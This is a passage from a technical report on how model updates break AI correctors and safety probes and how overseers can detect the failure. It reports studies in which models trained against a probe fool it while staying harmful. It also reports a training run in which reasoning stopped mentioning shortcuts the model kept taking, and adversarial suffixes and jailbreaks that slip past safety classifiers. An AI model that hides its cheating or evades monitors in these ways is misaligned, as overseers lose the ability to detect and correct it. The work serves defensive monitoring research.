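With three members, the corrector improves the score by 21% but makes the spread almost two and a half times as large as it should be. The excess spread nearly disappears with 100 members.

The main experiment used weekly average temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, up to six weeks ahead. The training data were *reforecasts* for 1959 to 2017, which are forecasts for past dates made with one fixed version of the model. Roberts trained a neural network in which the ensemble members exchange information, once with nine members and once with three. With nine, the network scored well, but its spread was about 20% too large. With three, the score looked even better, but the spread was 2.8 times the error, and both were far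 larger than in the raw forecasts.

Roberts then applied the network trained on nine-member forecasts to 100-member forecasts, where it still removed much of the model's average bias. Roberts also compared anomalies, the departures from what is normal for the time of year. The network seemed to improve the anomalies in nine-member forecasts from the second week to the sixth, but it appeared to make those in 100-member forecasts worse. The size of that loss is uncertain because the 100-member forecasts covered only 24 start dates, compared with 288 for the nine-member ones.

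The network was already unreliable with nine members, but the score did not reflect this. Data from later years did not reveal the problem either, because those forecasts also had nine members and Roberts scored them the same way.

A second network processed each member separately and exchanged information only between lead times. It gave almost the same results whether it trained on three or nine members, and whether it corrected nine or 100. Most of its benefit came from removing the average bias, and it made first-week anomalies slightly worse. Comparing spread with error would have exposed the first network's fault during training. A developer who relies on the score alone would need to test the corrector on ensembles of the size used in live forecasts.

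## What a model update does to AI correctors and monitors

A language model's corrector can go out of date, just as a MOS equation can. However, most of the direct evidence is about probes, which read activations to produce a score but do not edit the output. Correctors such as Kishore's logit module and HeadEdit also read activations, so an update that makes a probe less accurate could do the same to them.

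Ji and colleagues applied the corrector Aligner to eleven base models without retraining it, and Vernikos and colleagues applied their grammar corrector to three sizes of PaLM. Neither group kept a corrector in place while a developer replaced a model with its successor, so their results are only indirect evidence about upgrades.

### How a probe goes out of date

A linear probe multiplies each number in the list of activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far a prompt's activations extend along it. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts form two equally wide, bell-shaped clouds of points, and the probe's direction runs from the centre of one to the centre of the other. The probe ranks the prompts with an AUC of 0.95. An update then leaves the clouds as far apart as before but turns the line between them:

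| Turn | AUC of the old probe | Share of the fault that an old corrector removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.92 | 75% |
| 60° | 0.79 | 25% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0% |

A newly trained probe would score 0.95 in every row, because the two groups are still equally easy to separate.

The last column describes a corrector that, like HeadEdit, measures how far the activations extend along a stored direction and subtracts that amount. If the update turns the fault's direction by 60 degrees, the corrector measures only half of the fault. Only half of what it subtracts lies along the fault's new direction, so it removes a quarter of the fault. It also changes the activations in ways unrelated to the fault, so an outdated corrector can add new errors to the text, whereas an outdated probe gives wrong scores.

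An update can also shift every score by the same amount, the failure that Shire and Kim found and that AUC does not show.

In all these cases the system keeps running normally. A change of architecture is easier to notice. Kishore's module, for example, cannot run on a model with a different width or vocabulary.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan measured how often probes go out of date after twelve kinds of update to two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five of the updates were forms of *quantization*, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Three were LoRA adaptations, trained for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal information. Three more merged the same adaptations permanently into the weights. The last, QLoRA, was a safety adaptation trained on top of a quantized model.

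Duan trained probes to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Duan calls the probes for the last of these refusal-compliance probes. Each probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Duan trained the probes at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the data, then froze them and ran them on the updated models. Each cell of the benchmark is one frozen probe run on one updated model. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells.

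A fall in AUC of 0.05 or more counted as a large drop, and a probe whose AUC ended below 0.70 counted as unusable:

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the form | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

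The gap does not depend on the exact definition of a large drop. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization caused large drops in fewer than 7% of cells, and each kind of fine-tuning did so in more than 35%. Duan suggests that quantization rarely harms the probes because it is designed to preserve what the model computes, while nothing in fine-tuning keeps the activations from shifting.

QLoRA's higher rate may come partly from its data rather than from the quantized base, because its adaptation used only safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data.

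The evidence is also narrower than the number of cells suggests, because all 2,520 cells come from 21 updated models. Fourteen of these are fine-tuned, but six of those are merged versions whose failures almost exactly match those of the unmerged ones, which leaves eight separate training runs. Duan trained the safety adaptation three times from different random starts, and the median changes in AUC differed by no more than 0.024. This makes it unlikely that the result came from one unusual run, but it does not show that other models or training data would give the same rates.

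The four kinds of probe differed greatly:

| Probe | Median AUC before the update | Large drops | Unusable | Median loss of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 11.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | 3.3 points |

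These rates include the quantized models, so they understate how often large drops follow fine-tuning. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. At least 344 of the 360 large drops among the privacy probes therefore followed fine-tuning. That means at least 82% of the fine-tuned privacy cells had large drops, compared with at most 12% of the fine-tuned refusal cells.

Privacy probes started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller loss was enough to make them unusable. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model specifically on text with personal information, which probably changed the activations these probes read. The high-stakes probes used prompts written from templates, so their rate may not apply to real conversations. They also lost the most recall at the 1% false-alarm rate, although their AUC held up fairly well.

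The low rate for refusal probes may not hold elsewhere. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained ordinary probes on the same collection of prompts, then fine-tuned two Qwen models, including the 7-billion-parameter one from Duan's benchmark, to refuse harmful requests. The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average.

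Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the cells, and these probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. The signal had moved rather than disappeared, as in the example of the turning clouds. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones.

A smaller check is less reassuring for correctors that act while the model writes. In 12 cells, Duan found that probes that read the prompt lost 0.030 of AUC, while probes that read the model's answer lost 0.082.

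All the updated models were modified copies of one of the two original checkpoints, with the same layers and vocabulary. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about routine maintenance but little about a new generation of model, which the developer may have trained from scratch.

### Checking a reported collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's final-token activation vectors, each scaled to length 1. The data were 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They then disturbed the test comments' activations without changing the classifier. AUC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, the level of random guessing, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, or 14%. Most of the wrong answers had more than 80% confidence.

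Sahoo and colleagues simulated model updates in this experiment instead of using real ones, mainly by adding random noise to every coordinate. They list how large the changes from real updates are as an open question.

The noise was also far larger than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree. That would be right if the whole disturbance had length 0.02. But the formula in the paper adds noise of that size separately to each of 896 coordinates:

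length of the noise ≈ 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any list of activations, so it turns the list by the angle whose tangent is 0.6, or about 31 degrees. The appendix uses the same arithmetic to calculate the signal-to-noise ratio, where 896 × 0.0004 = 0.36, the square of 0.6. The paper reports no measured angle that would support the smaller figure.

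That signal-to-noise calculation does not explain the collapse either. It gives a ratio of about 2.8 (1/0.36), and the appendix treats any ratio below 3 as reducing classification to chance. But the ratio compares squared quantities, so a typical score is still about 1.7 times as large as the noise. Noise of that size would change the classifier's decision in only about 5% of typical cases. The calculation relies on rough guesses about the classifier's weights, and the real classifier may have been more sensitive, but the formula predicts a gradual decline.

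Another simulated change is harder to reconcile with the result. Sahoo and colleagues added the same small vector to the activations of every comment. This changes all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, so the ranking of the comments, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change. Yet they report that AUC fell to between about 0.46 and 0.52 for every type of disturbance. Either the code didn't match the formulas, or the drop had another cause.

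The paper also concludes that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to detect. Its evidence is that the two groups of comments overlapped more in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the greater overlap could be due to tuning, size or both.

The finding about confidence is more believable because it follows from how such classifiers work. A logistic classifier's confidence depends on how far the score is from zero. Noise can push a score from one side of zero to the other without bringing scores closer to zero on average, so the classifier can be wrong more often and remain just as confident. Steady average confidence therefore doesn't show that a monitor still works. Duan's figures are the better guide to the likely size of the damage because they come from real updates. Fine-tuning made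 about one probe in seven unusable, and the typical loss was a few hundredths of AUC.

### Updates that train against the monitor

None of the fine-tuning in Duan's benchmark used the probes, but a developer may train a base model to lower a monitor's score, hoping that the model's behaviour will improve too. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on two models that readily answered harmful requests and, in a separate experiment on honesty, on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and training changed the model to lower the score. A penalty for straying too far from the original model protected its general abilities.

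With a frozen probe, the model soon satisfied the training objective completely, but the average harmfulness of its answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations to the side of the boundary that the probe classifies as harmless, without changing the behaviour the probe was supposed to detect.

The researchers then refitted the probe after each change to the model by running the same labelled examples through the current version. This time harmfulness fell substantially. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe's design.

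New probes could still detect both properties afterwards. Their AUC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the originals. Training against a monitor therefore does not necessarily hide the behaviour from every later monitor. The paper tested small models with limited training and leaves open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

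The behaviour did not always improve in the way an overseer would want. In the harmfulness experiment, the selected models refused outright in at most 1% of cases. They often reinterpreted the request as harmless, and many answers, especially from one model, were incoherent. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent.

A developer who trains against one probe should reserve another for testing, because a low score from the first may mean only that the model has learned to score low on it. Correctors create the same problem. If a developer rewards the base model for answers the corrector doesn't change, the number of corrections will fall. The answers may have improved, or the model may have learned to make mistakes the corrector misses.

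Written reasoning can also become less useful as evidence if training puts direct pressure on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from one training run. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

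Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126. The number that the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would rise from 11 to 46. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would see a modest improvement even though the unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled. Correctors that edit an agent's thoughts, such as those of Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, would miss more unsafe plans after such training.

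Google took these figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. When the company hid the reasoning in a comparable run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, but two runs are too few to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Updating the monitor itself may also make it fail. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* examines three language models that act as safety filters and finds that fine-tuning them on entirely harmless data can destroy their ability to tell harmful from harmless text. The refusal rate of one, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero. Aligner is also a fine-tuned language model, so adapting it to a specialised field could damage it similarly.

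### Carrying a monitor to a different model

Two models trained separately can represent the same information in different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length. On trivia questions, the moved probes did no better than chance.

Their remedy is to describe each prompt by its relation to other prompts. Moschella and colleagues introduced these *relative representations* in 2023. A developer who wants a portable probe proceeds as follows:

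1. Choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos used 300 for some tasks and 600 for others.
2. Run the anchors through the first model and store their activations.
3. Run each training prompt through the same model and measure the angle between its activations and those of each anchor.
4. Train the probe on these lists of angles instead of on the activations.
5. Run the same anchors through the second model, measure the angles there and apply the probe unchanged.

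The angle between two lists of activations u and v is:

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Suppose a prompt's activations lie 20 degrees from those of an anchor about poisons and 70 degrees from those of an anchor about cooking. A second model may use different coordinates, but if it represents the same prompts as similar, the two angles will be about the same. The list of angles has one entry per anchor, so its length doesn't depend on the model's width. Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, to avoid matching layers between models.

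They trained probes on several models and chose the one that worked best on the other models in that group. They then applied it to a model left out of the group, without using any of that model's labels. These are some of the average AUCs:

| What the probe predicts | Probe trained on the same model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Right answer, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
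| Whether the model's answer is unsafe, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether the model's answer is unsafe, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether the model's mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The drop on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, came mainly from one weak model, Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained on that model worked well, but every probe from another model performed close to chance.

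AUC again understates the loss in practice. In a related test, probes predicted a model's own verdict on whether its answer was safe. Moving the probe to another model lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.890, but the share of cases it missed at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 24.0%.

Some transfers failed completely. A probe for mathematics solutions scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although one trained directly on that model reached about 0.79. GPT-OSS-20B therefore represents whether its solutions are correct, but in a way the transferred probe could not use. Bakker and Louizos suggest that part of the reason may be that GPT-OSS-20B, unlike the models that supplied the probes, sends each token through only some of its components. Transfer to the same model worked well on trivia questions, with an average AUC of 0.94, so success on one task does not guarantee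 success on another.

Model size also affects transfer. Probes transferred better from a small model to a large one than the reverse, which helps developers who upgrade to larger models. On MMLU, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, nearly as high as the 0.960 of a probe trained on the large model. Transfer from the large model to the small one was close to chance, though even the small model's own probe scored only 0.682.

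Newer models are also harder to test because they give few unsafe answers. Three newer models outside the original group gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the BeaverTails prompts. At those rates, a test of 200 answers would contain between two and ten unsafe ones, too few for a reliable estimate. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred safety probe scored 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, so it could be useless or fairly good.

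The method also helped when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned a model instead of replacing it. In their refusal experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 in AUC, while the portable ones lost 0.001 to 0.012. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 and the portable ones lost 0.033 to 0.042.

The anchors may not be the only reason the portable probes did better. The portable probes read six layers at once, whereas each ordinary probe read one. When Bakker and Louizos used anchors with only one layer at a time, the probes on the larger model lost more than the ordinary ones in every setting. Combining layers therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the comparison included no ordinary probe that read all six. Running the anchors through the updated model again did not reliably reduce the losses and sometimes increased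 them. If fine-tuning had simply rotated all the activations together, rerunning the anchors should have restored the original angles.

### Which correctors should survive an upgrade

The AI studies do not classify correctors by how well they should work after an upgrade, but the contrast between MOS and perfect prog suggests a way to do so. By analogy, a corrector should still work after an upgrade if it judges text by a standard independent of the text's author, but not if it has learned a particular model's errors.

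Temperature scaling is similar to MOS. Suppose the old model was overconfident, and the overseer fitted a temperature of 2. The new model is well calibrated, so when it states 90% confidence in a yes-or-no answer, it is right 90% of the time. The old corrector lowers that 90% to 75%, making the new model underconfident, just as an old MOS equation makes an unbiased forecast too cold.

A fact-checker with web search is closer to perfect prog, because whether a claim about a mountain's height is false doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The fact-checker may still need adjusting if the new model phrases its claims differently.

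What a corrector reads matters as well as what it has learned:

| Corrector | Reads | Learned from | Likely effect of an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker with web search | Text | Outside sources | Still finds false claims, but may have fewer to fix |
| Aligner | Text | Pairs of original and improved answers | Still helps weaker models, may harm stronger ones |
| Temperature scaling | Logits | One model's overconfidence | Corrects too much or too little |
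| HeadEdit | Activations | Differences between one model's good and bad answers | May miss the fault and change something else |

Only the second row has been tested directly, and that test compared different models, not successive versions of one model. Aligner's results partly fit the analogy. Aligner improved the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 2, although neither model wrote the faulty answers it was trained on. This suggests that it learned something more general than Alpaca-7B's errors, but the language models of 2023 had many faults in common, so a corrector that had learned only Alpaca's errors might also have helped the others.

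Aligner also made Llama2-70B-Chat less helpful on one set of questions. This would be unexpected with perfect prog, which treats observations as the truth, because a better weather model brings its forecasts closer to those observations. Aligner's standard comes from answers that people and models wrote in 2023, and a better language model can surpass it. The corrector then makes good answers worse by moving them towards that lower standard, as Vernikos and colleagues' corrector did with PaLM-540B.

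The results of Bakker and Louizos are another case that only partly fits the analogy. Probes for the right answer to an MMLU question, which does not depend on the model answering, moved between models without loss. Probes for whether a model will solve a mathematics problem, which depends on that model's weaknesses, lost some accuracy and failed on GPT-OSS-20B. Both results fit the analogy, but those for unsafe answers do not. The probes for unsafe answers also had an independent standard, since a separate safety model had labelled every answer, yet on BeaverTails they kept only 81% of their advantage over chance, compared with 88% for the mathematics probes. An independent standard is therefore not enough for a monitor to transfer without loss if it has to apply that standard through one model's activations.

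Portable probes most closely resemble Kalnay's hybrid, in which a new model requires changing only the translation of its forecasts into reanalysis values. With portable probes, the angles to the anchors take the place of the reanalysis values, and the probe stays the same. Adapting the probe to a new model requires only running the anchors through that model, with no labels. The translation is the weak point because the angles have no correct values to check it against, whereas a weather service can check its translation against reanalysis values for the same dates. On GPT-OSS-20B, the mathematics probe failed even though every step of the procedure ran as intended, and only labelled answers from that model revealed the failure.

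## Detecting a correction that has stopped working

A weather service soon finds out when a correction goes wrong. It can check today's forecast of tomorrow's maximum temperature against a thermometer tomorrow evening, and a ten-day forecast after ten days. It can check every forecast this way at almost no extra cost, and the thermometer reading does not depend on the forecast. Suppose an upgrade shifts the corrected forecasts for a station by 2°F, and the random error has a standard deviation of 3°F. After 30 independent days, the average error has a standard error of 3/√30, or about 0.55°F, so the shift is easy to detect even at one station.

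Few AI answers can be checked against a direct measurement. Tests can check a program, but a person may have to judge whether advice was harmful, and a user who receives a convincing falsehood may never find out. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) examines classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Labels for these classifiers seldom arrive in real time, so accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without any error signal, and a periodic evaluation might find the problem only days or weeks later.

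### Why the corrector's own confidence is a poor alarm

A corrector uses the same weights to compute its correction and its confidence. An update to the base model can make the correction wrong without changing those weights, so its confidence may stay just as high. When Sahoo and colleagues simulated such updates, confidence fell far less than accuracy.

A monitor can fail while still reporting normal-looking scores. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro, to rate 100 prompts within a limit of 16 tokens. None of them returned a valid score for any prompt, because hidden reasoning used up the tokens. If the software reads an empty reply as a default score, the monitor appears to be working.

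*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The share among all failures is probably higher, because the collection cannot include incidents that nobody noticed. In one case Bajaj cites, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Measuring diversity would have revealed that failure. Other failures do not affect any signal the system produces, so finding them requires new evidence, such as a person's judgement.

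### Comparing inputs and scores with a reference period

The easiest check is to compare the corrector's recent scores with scores the overseer stored when the system was working well, which requires no labels. The overseer can make the same comparison for the length, language or topic of the prompts.

A common measure is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic*, the largest gap between the two sets in the share of scores at or below any value. Suppose 90% of the reference scores were 0.2 or lower, but only 65% of the latest 100 scores are. The gap at 0.2 is 0.25, and this is the statistic if no other value gives a larger gap. An alarm goes off when the statistic passes a threshold.

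Leong tested this alarm on four safety classifiers, two with 86 million parameters and two with 8 or 9 billion. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one new type. The five types were paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), and harmful requests with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. Testing each classifier on each type with 20 random seeds and two window lengths made 800 tests.

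The alarm went off in all 800, but in 106 of them it went off before the new prompts arrived or on a matching stream without new prompts. That leaves 694 valid detections, or 86.8%. The average delay was about 40 prompts with a window of 100 scores and 46 with a window of 200. It ranged from 24 prompts, for a small classifier on jailbreaks, to 94, for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish.

These delays apply when traffic changes abruptly and completely. In a simulation where the new prompts were only part of the traffic, their share had to be 20% for the KS alarm to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Even 4% is 40 times the one-in-1,000 failure rate that might worry an overseer.

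False alarms occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a system with 100,000 prompts a day would have 4 to 19 false alarms daily. The real number could be higher because some of the prompts used to measure false alarms were also used to set the thresholds. When Leong gave one classifier a more varied mix of harmless prompts, including code, creative writing and long conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on that mix lowered the rate to 2.6%, so overseers should calibrate the alarm on their own traffic.

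The study measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so a working classifier could set off the alarm just by giving them high scores. Leong also tested the alarms on 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes had fooled one of the small classifiers. That classifier's alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of them received scores close to those of harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the alarm was unreliable for every classifier, but the weakness is general, because a fault that the corrector scores as normal does not shift the distribution of scores.

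### Restoring the promised coverage

Leong also tested whether *conformal prediction* could limit the damage after an alarm. This method gives each prompt a set of possible labels:

1. For each labelled prompt from the reference period, subtract the probability that the classifier gave the true label from 1.
2. Find the value that 90% of the results do not exceed.
3. For a new prompt, keep every label whose result is no higher than that value. If both labels remain, or neither does, the system abstains and can pass the prompt to a person.

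As long as new prompts resemble the old ones, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This share is called coverage. When the traffic changes, the guarantee no longer holds, and the standard remedy is to give more weight to those old prompts that most resemble the new ones. The table shows the coverage that each classifier lost after the change and regained through reweighting, in percentage points:

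| Classifier | Jailbreaks: lost, regained | Paraphrases: lost, regained | Suffixes: lost, regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5, 16.0 | 51.5, 39.0 | 32.5, 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0, 2.0 | 51.5, 0.5 | −2.0, 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0, 2.0 | 71.5, 1.5 | 26.0, 10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5, 7.5 | 72.5, 0.5 | 44.5, 6.0 |

Reweighting helped substantially only with DeBERTa, and only on some types of prompt. On paraphrases, DeBERTa's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%. Reweighting raised it to 78.5%, still well below the 90% guarantee.

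The weights came from a second model, which learned to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's activations, lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers and only 300 old prompts, it usually separated the two groups perfectly. It therefore treated every old prompt as unlike the new ones and gave them all the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as not reweighting them. Reducing the lists to 32 numbers raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this on the other types of prompt.

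The test was also unusually hard. All the old labelled prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so there were no labelled examples of harm to reweight. Reweighting might do better on ordinary traffic, but an overseer should label some new cases before assuming that coverage has recovered.

### Counting the edits

The overseer can also record how often the corrector changes an answer and by how much. The size of an edit can be measured by the number of words changed or, for a logit corrector, the KL divergence from the base model. If a corrector edits an average of 3% of 10,000 answers a day, the daily count is typically within about 17 of 300, so a fall to 200 would be noticeable the same day.

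However, the count does not explain the fall. The base model may have improved, or the corrector may no longer recognise its faults. Two changes can also cancel out, as in this invented example of 10,000 answers a day:

| | Before an update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 200 | 400 |
| Faulty answers edited | 160 | 160 |
| Sound answers edited | 98 | 96 |
| Total edits | 258 | 256 |
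| Faulty answers missed | 40 | 240 |

The number of edits hardly changes, but six times as many faulty answers get through. If a corrector always makes the same adjustment, such as subtracting 2 degrees, the record of its edits contains no information about accuracy.

### Replaying a fixed set of prompts

After every change, the overseer can run a fixed set of prompts through the whole system and compare the outcomes with earlier ones. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend such regression tests for general-purpose assistants because an update can silently change validated behaviour.

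As when testing the corrector itself, the overseer should count changes in both directions. If 40 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, the difference is (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20), or 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, the overseer should first replay the set twice on the unchanged system to see how many outcomes change anyway.

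A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the faults that those prompts trigger. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming assistant worse in March and April 2026 without altering the underlying models. One change contained a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. A set of single prompts would never have triggered this bug. Code reviews and automated tests also missed it, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

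The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released it. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

### Labelling a random sample

Labelling is the most expensive check, but it measures the failure rate directly. The sample has to be random, because user complaints overrepresent the faults that users notice. The number of labels depends on the old failure rate p₀ and the new rate p₁ that the overseer wants to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change (its *power*), the usual approximation is:

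n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The two terms in the numerator are 0.359 and 0.513. Their sum divided by 0.15 is 5.81, and the square of that is about 34. The same formula gives much larger numbers for small or rare changes:

| Change | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 95% to 80% | 34 |
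| Accuracy falls from 80% to 77% | about 1,600 |
| A rare failure rises from 0.1% to 0.3% | about 3,700 |

Someone who labels 100 answers a day could detect the first change within a day but would need 37 days to detect the last. The approximation also slightly underestimates the number of cases needed, because failures come in whole numbers. With 3,700 cases, keeping false alarms below 5% requires a threshold of eight failures, which gives 86% power. Reaching 90% power takes about 3,900 cases.

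Labelling mistakes further increase the number of labels needed. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as failures, a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3% looks like a rise from about 1.1% to 1.3%. Detecting that takes about 25,500 labels, even if the reviewers catch every real failure. A second review of each reported failure would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work.

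Repeated tests also need a stricter threshold. An overseer who runs a test at the 5% significance level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reviewers will miss faults they cannot recognise, such as well-hidden sabotage in code, however many outputs they check.

### Whether the base model is really frozen

To replay prompts after every change, an overseer has to know when changes happen. Many companies use a base model through an API, an interface that sends prompts to the provider's computers and returns the answers. The provider may change the weights, compress the model or alter the serving software without changing the model's name.

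Some of these changes are accidents. In August and early September 2025, infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). One lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to a status report quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). The bugs went undetected for weeks even though they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*).

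Customers can test for changes to a model themselves. Chauvin and colleagues look for short prompts on which two first tokens tie for the highest logit. At temperature 0, a model should always give the same first token, but when two are tied, tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one appears. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two appears. The test samples five such prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed, the three samples from an evenly tied prompt match a quarter of the time, but the samples match on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

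The researchers ran this test daily for 23 days on 53 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. They found eight lasting changes. In one of them, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters, a change it had announced in its public changelog. A corrector that reads only text would have kept running on the new model's output with no error message.

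An earlier test uses more information from the API but works with fewer providers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over 24 queries with averages over the next 24. It costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but log probabilities are available from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

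In more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI, and 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and the test does not show whether the weights or the serving software changed. The count probably leaves out many small changes, because the researchers set a very high threshold.

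Other tests analyse longer answers. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of the text such as word count and the share of long words. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that checked a model every hour and detected almost every deliberate change at the next check. The exception was lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three tests reliably detected 8-bit compressed versions of two models. Failing to detect compression may matter less than it seems, since Duan found that compression seldom harmed probes.

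If a test detects a change, that is a reason to replay the fixed prompts and label new cases, but it is not evidence that the corrector has failed. A test that detects no change does not prove safety either. Running these tests through the API would not have detected the Claude Code problems, because the API had not changed.

### Keeping the raw output

An overseer should store the raw output as well as the corrected output, because a working corrector hides a decline in the base model. Suppose an update raises the base model's failure rate from 2% to 6%, and the corrector still repairs 90% of the failures. The failure rate for users rises only from 0.2% to 0.6%. By the formula above, detecting the change takes about 180 labelled raw outputs but about 1,860 corrected ones.

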